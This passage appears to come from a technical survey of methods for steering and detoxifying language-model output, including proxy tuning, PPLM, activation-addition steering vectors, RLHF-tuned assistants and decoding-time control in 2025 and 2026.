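Here z comes from a large untuned model, z⁺ from a small model tuned to be an assistant, and z⁻ from the same small model before tuning. The difference between the small models represents everything the tuning changed, including instruction following, whereas in DExperts it represented a single attribute. Liu, Han and colleagues reported that a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its official chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

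Korbak and colleagues' formula gives one reason why this can work. If RLHF brought the small model to its optimum, then for a whole text

log p⁺(x) − log p⁻(x) = r(x)/β − log Z

The difference between a small model's log-probability after RLHF and before it equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant. Adding this difference to the large model's log-probability gives p(x) exp(r(x)/β), up to a constant factor, which is the distribution RLHF would target for the large model. In practice this holds only approximately, because training stops short of the optimum and decoding renormalizes the probabilities at every token.

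### From gradients to fixed steering vectors

PPLM computes new gradients at every step to change the model's activations. Steering vectors change activations too, but a researcher works out the change once and then adds it whenever the model writes. A common recipe runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, say toxic and non-toxic ones, averages the activations at some layer over each set, and subtracts:

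v = average(h | non-toxic) − average(h | toxic)

During generation, the program adds cv to each activation h, where v is the steering vector and c is the control strength. This takes one addition per token and no gradients. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* (2023) that even one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", could give a usable vector.

The two methods are closer than they look. Suppose PPLM's classifier were a linear one with weights w and could act directly on its input h. With σ for the classifier's probability of the wanted attribute, the gradient of its log-probability would be

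∇ log σ(w·h + b) = (1 − σ) w

The gradient points in the direction w for every text, and only its length depends on h. PPLM's usual setting for sentiment and toxicity makes every update the same length, so the gradient would reduce to a fixed steering vector. PPLM needs new gradients because it edits the cache in earlier layers, where the best change depends on how later layers process that text.

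This makes fixed vectors a natural simplification of PPLM, though the similarity doesn't show that they were derived from it. In their 2026 survey of earlier detoxification work, Saglam and Kalogerias put PPLM among the decoding methods and list vector-based steering separately. Of the 13 earlier methods they compare, PPLM is the only one that needs gradients while the model generates text.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) suggests that training data affects how well steering vectors work. Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo on different mixtures of clean and toxic web text. In models trained on more toxic text, the activations separated toxicity more cleanly from other features. These models wrote more toxic text without steering, but steering removed the toxicity more easily. Once steered, they had a better balance between low toxicity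 and general ability than models trained only on clean data.

The result complicates the case for filtering toxic text out of training data. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made a model less toxic, but they didn't steer its activations along a fixed direction afterwards. A model that has seen little abuse may not represent it distinctly enough for a steering vector to target. However, the result comes from small models, and a developer who trains on toxic text, hoping to steer the model away from it later, depends on the steering always staying on.

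### Why assistants came to rely on tuning

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, was a version of GPT-3 tuned first on human-written demonstrations and then with RLHF. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 given the same instruction, as scored by Perspective. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When prompted to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

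InstructGPT looks less impressive than DExperts as a detoxification method. DExperts cut toxicity probability on GPT-2 Large by three quarters, although the two were evaluated on different measures. But human feedback had taught InstructGPT to follow instructions, and respectfulness was one of many things a user could ask for. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. A toxicity classifier could not have produced that improvement, because most of what people want from an assistant has nothing to do with toxicity.

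Cost also gave companies good reason to prefer tuning over steering at decoding time. Mudgal and colleagues observe that tuned models are efficient to run but leave little room to adjust the reward afterwards, while decoding-time methods are easier to adjust but less efficient. A company that serves one assistant to millions of people pays for training once but pays for generation with every response. The companies that built the largest models could also afford to fine-tune them, which most researchers couldn't.

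A reward model can also combine many preferences, whereas GeDi and DExperts need new guide models for each attribute. A tuned model needs no second network or matching tokenizer when it generates text.

### Decoding-time control in 2025 and 2026

Research on steering has continued alongside tuning, often on models that have had no safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because, they explain, such models are more likely to produce toxic text when provoked. They closely followed the procedure Liu and colleagues used in 2021, including the 20-token continuations. They argue for working at decoding time because tuned models may need retraining whenever the safety targets change.

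TRACE (Weng et al., 2025) also allows the attribute to be changed with little computation. DSCD (Dong et al., 2025) steers chat models that have already had safety training, so it supplements tuning.

Researchers have also applied the Bayesian account of RLHF to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves Korbak and colleagues' equivalence again for an agent's whole sequence of steps, in order to simulate reinforcement learning on agents whose weights are inaccessible. Liu and colleagues also lacked access to the model's weights when they steered GPT-3.

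The clearest commercial use of decoding-time control is to enforce a format. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, introduced in 2024, blocks any token that would break the developer's specified data format. A program can check a format exactly at every token, so the provider doesn't have to estimate how the text will end, as FUDGE does, or rely on a classifier's toxicity scores.
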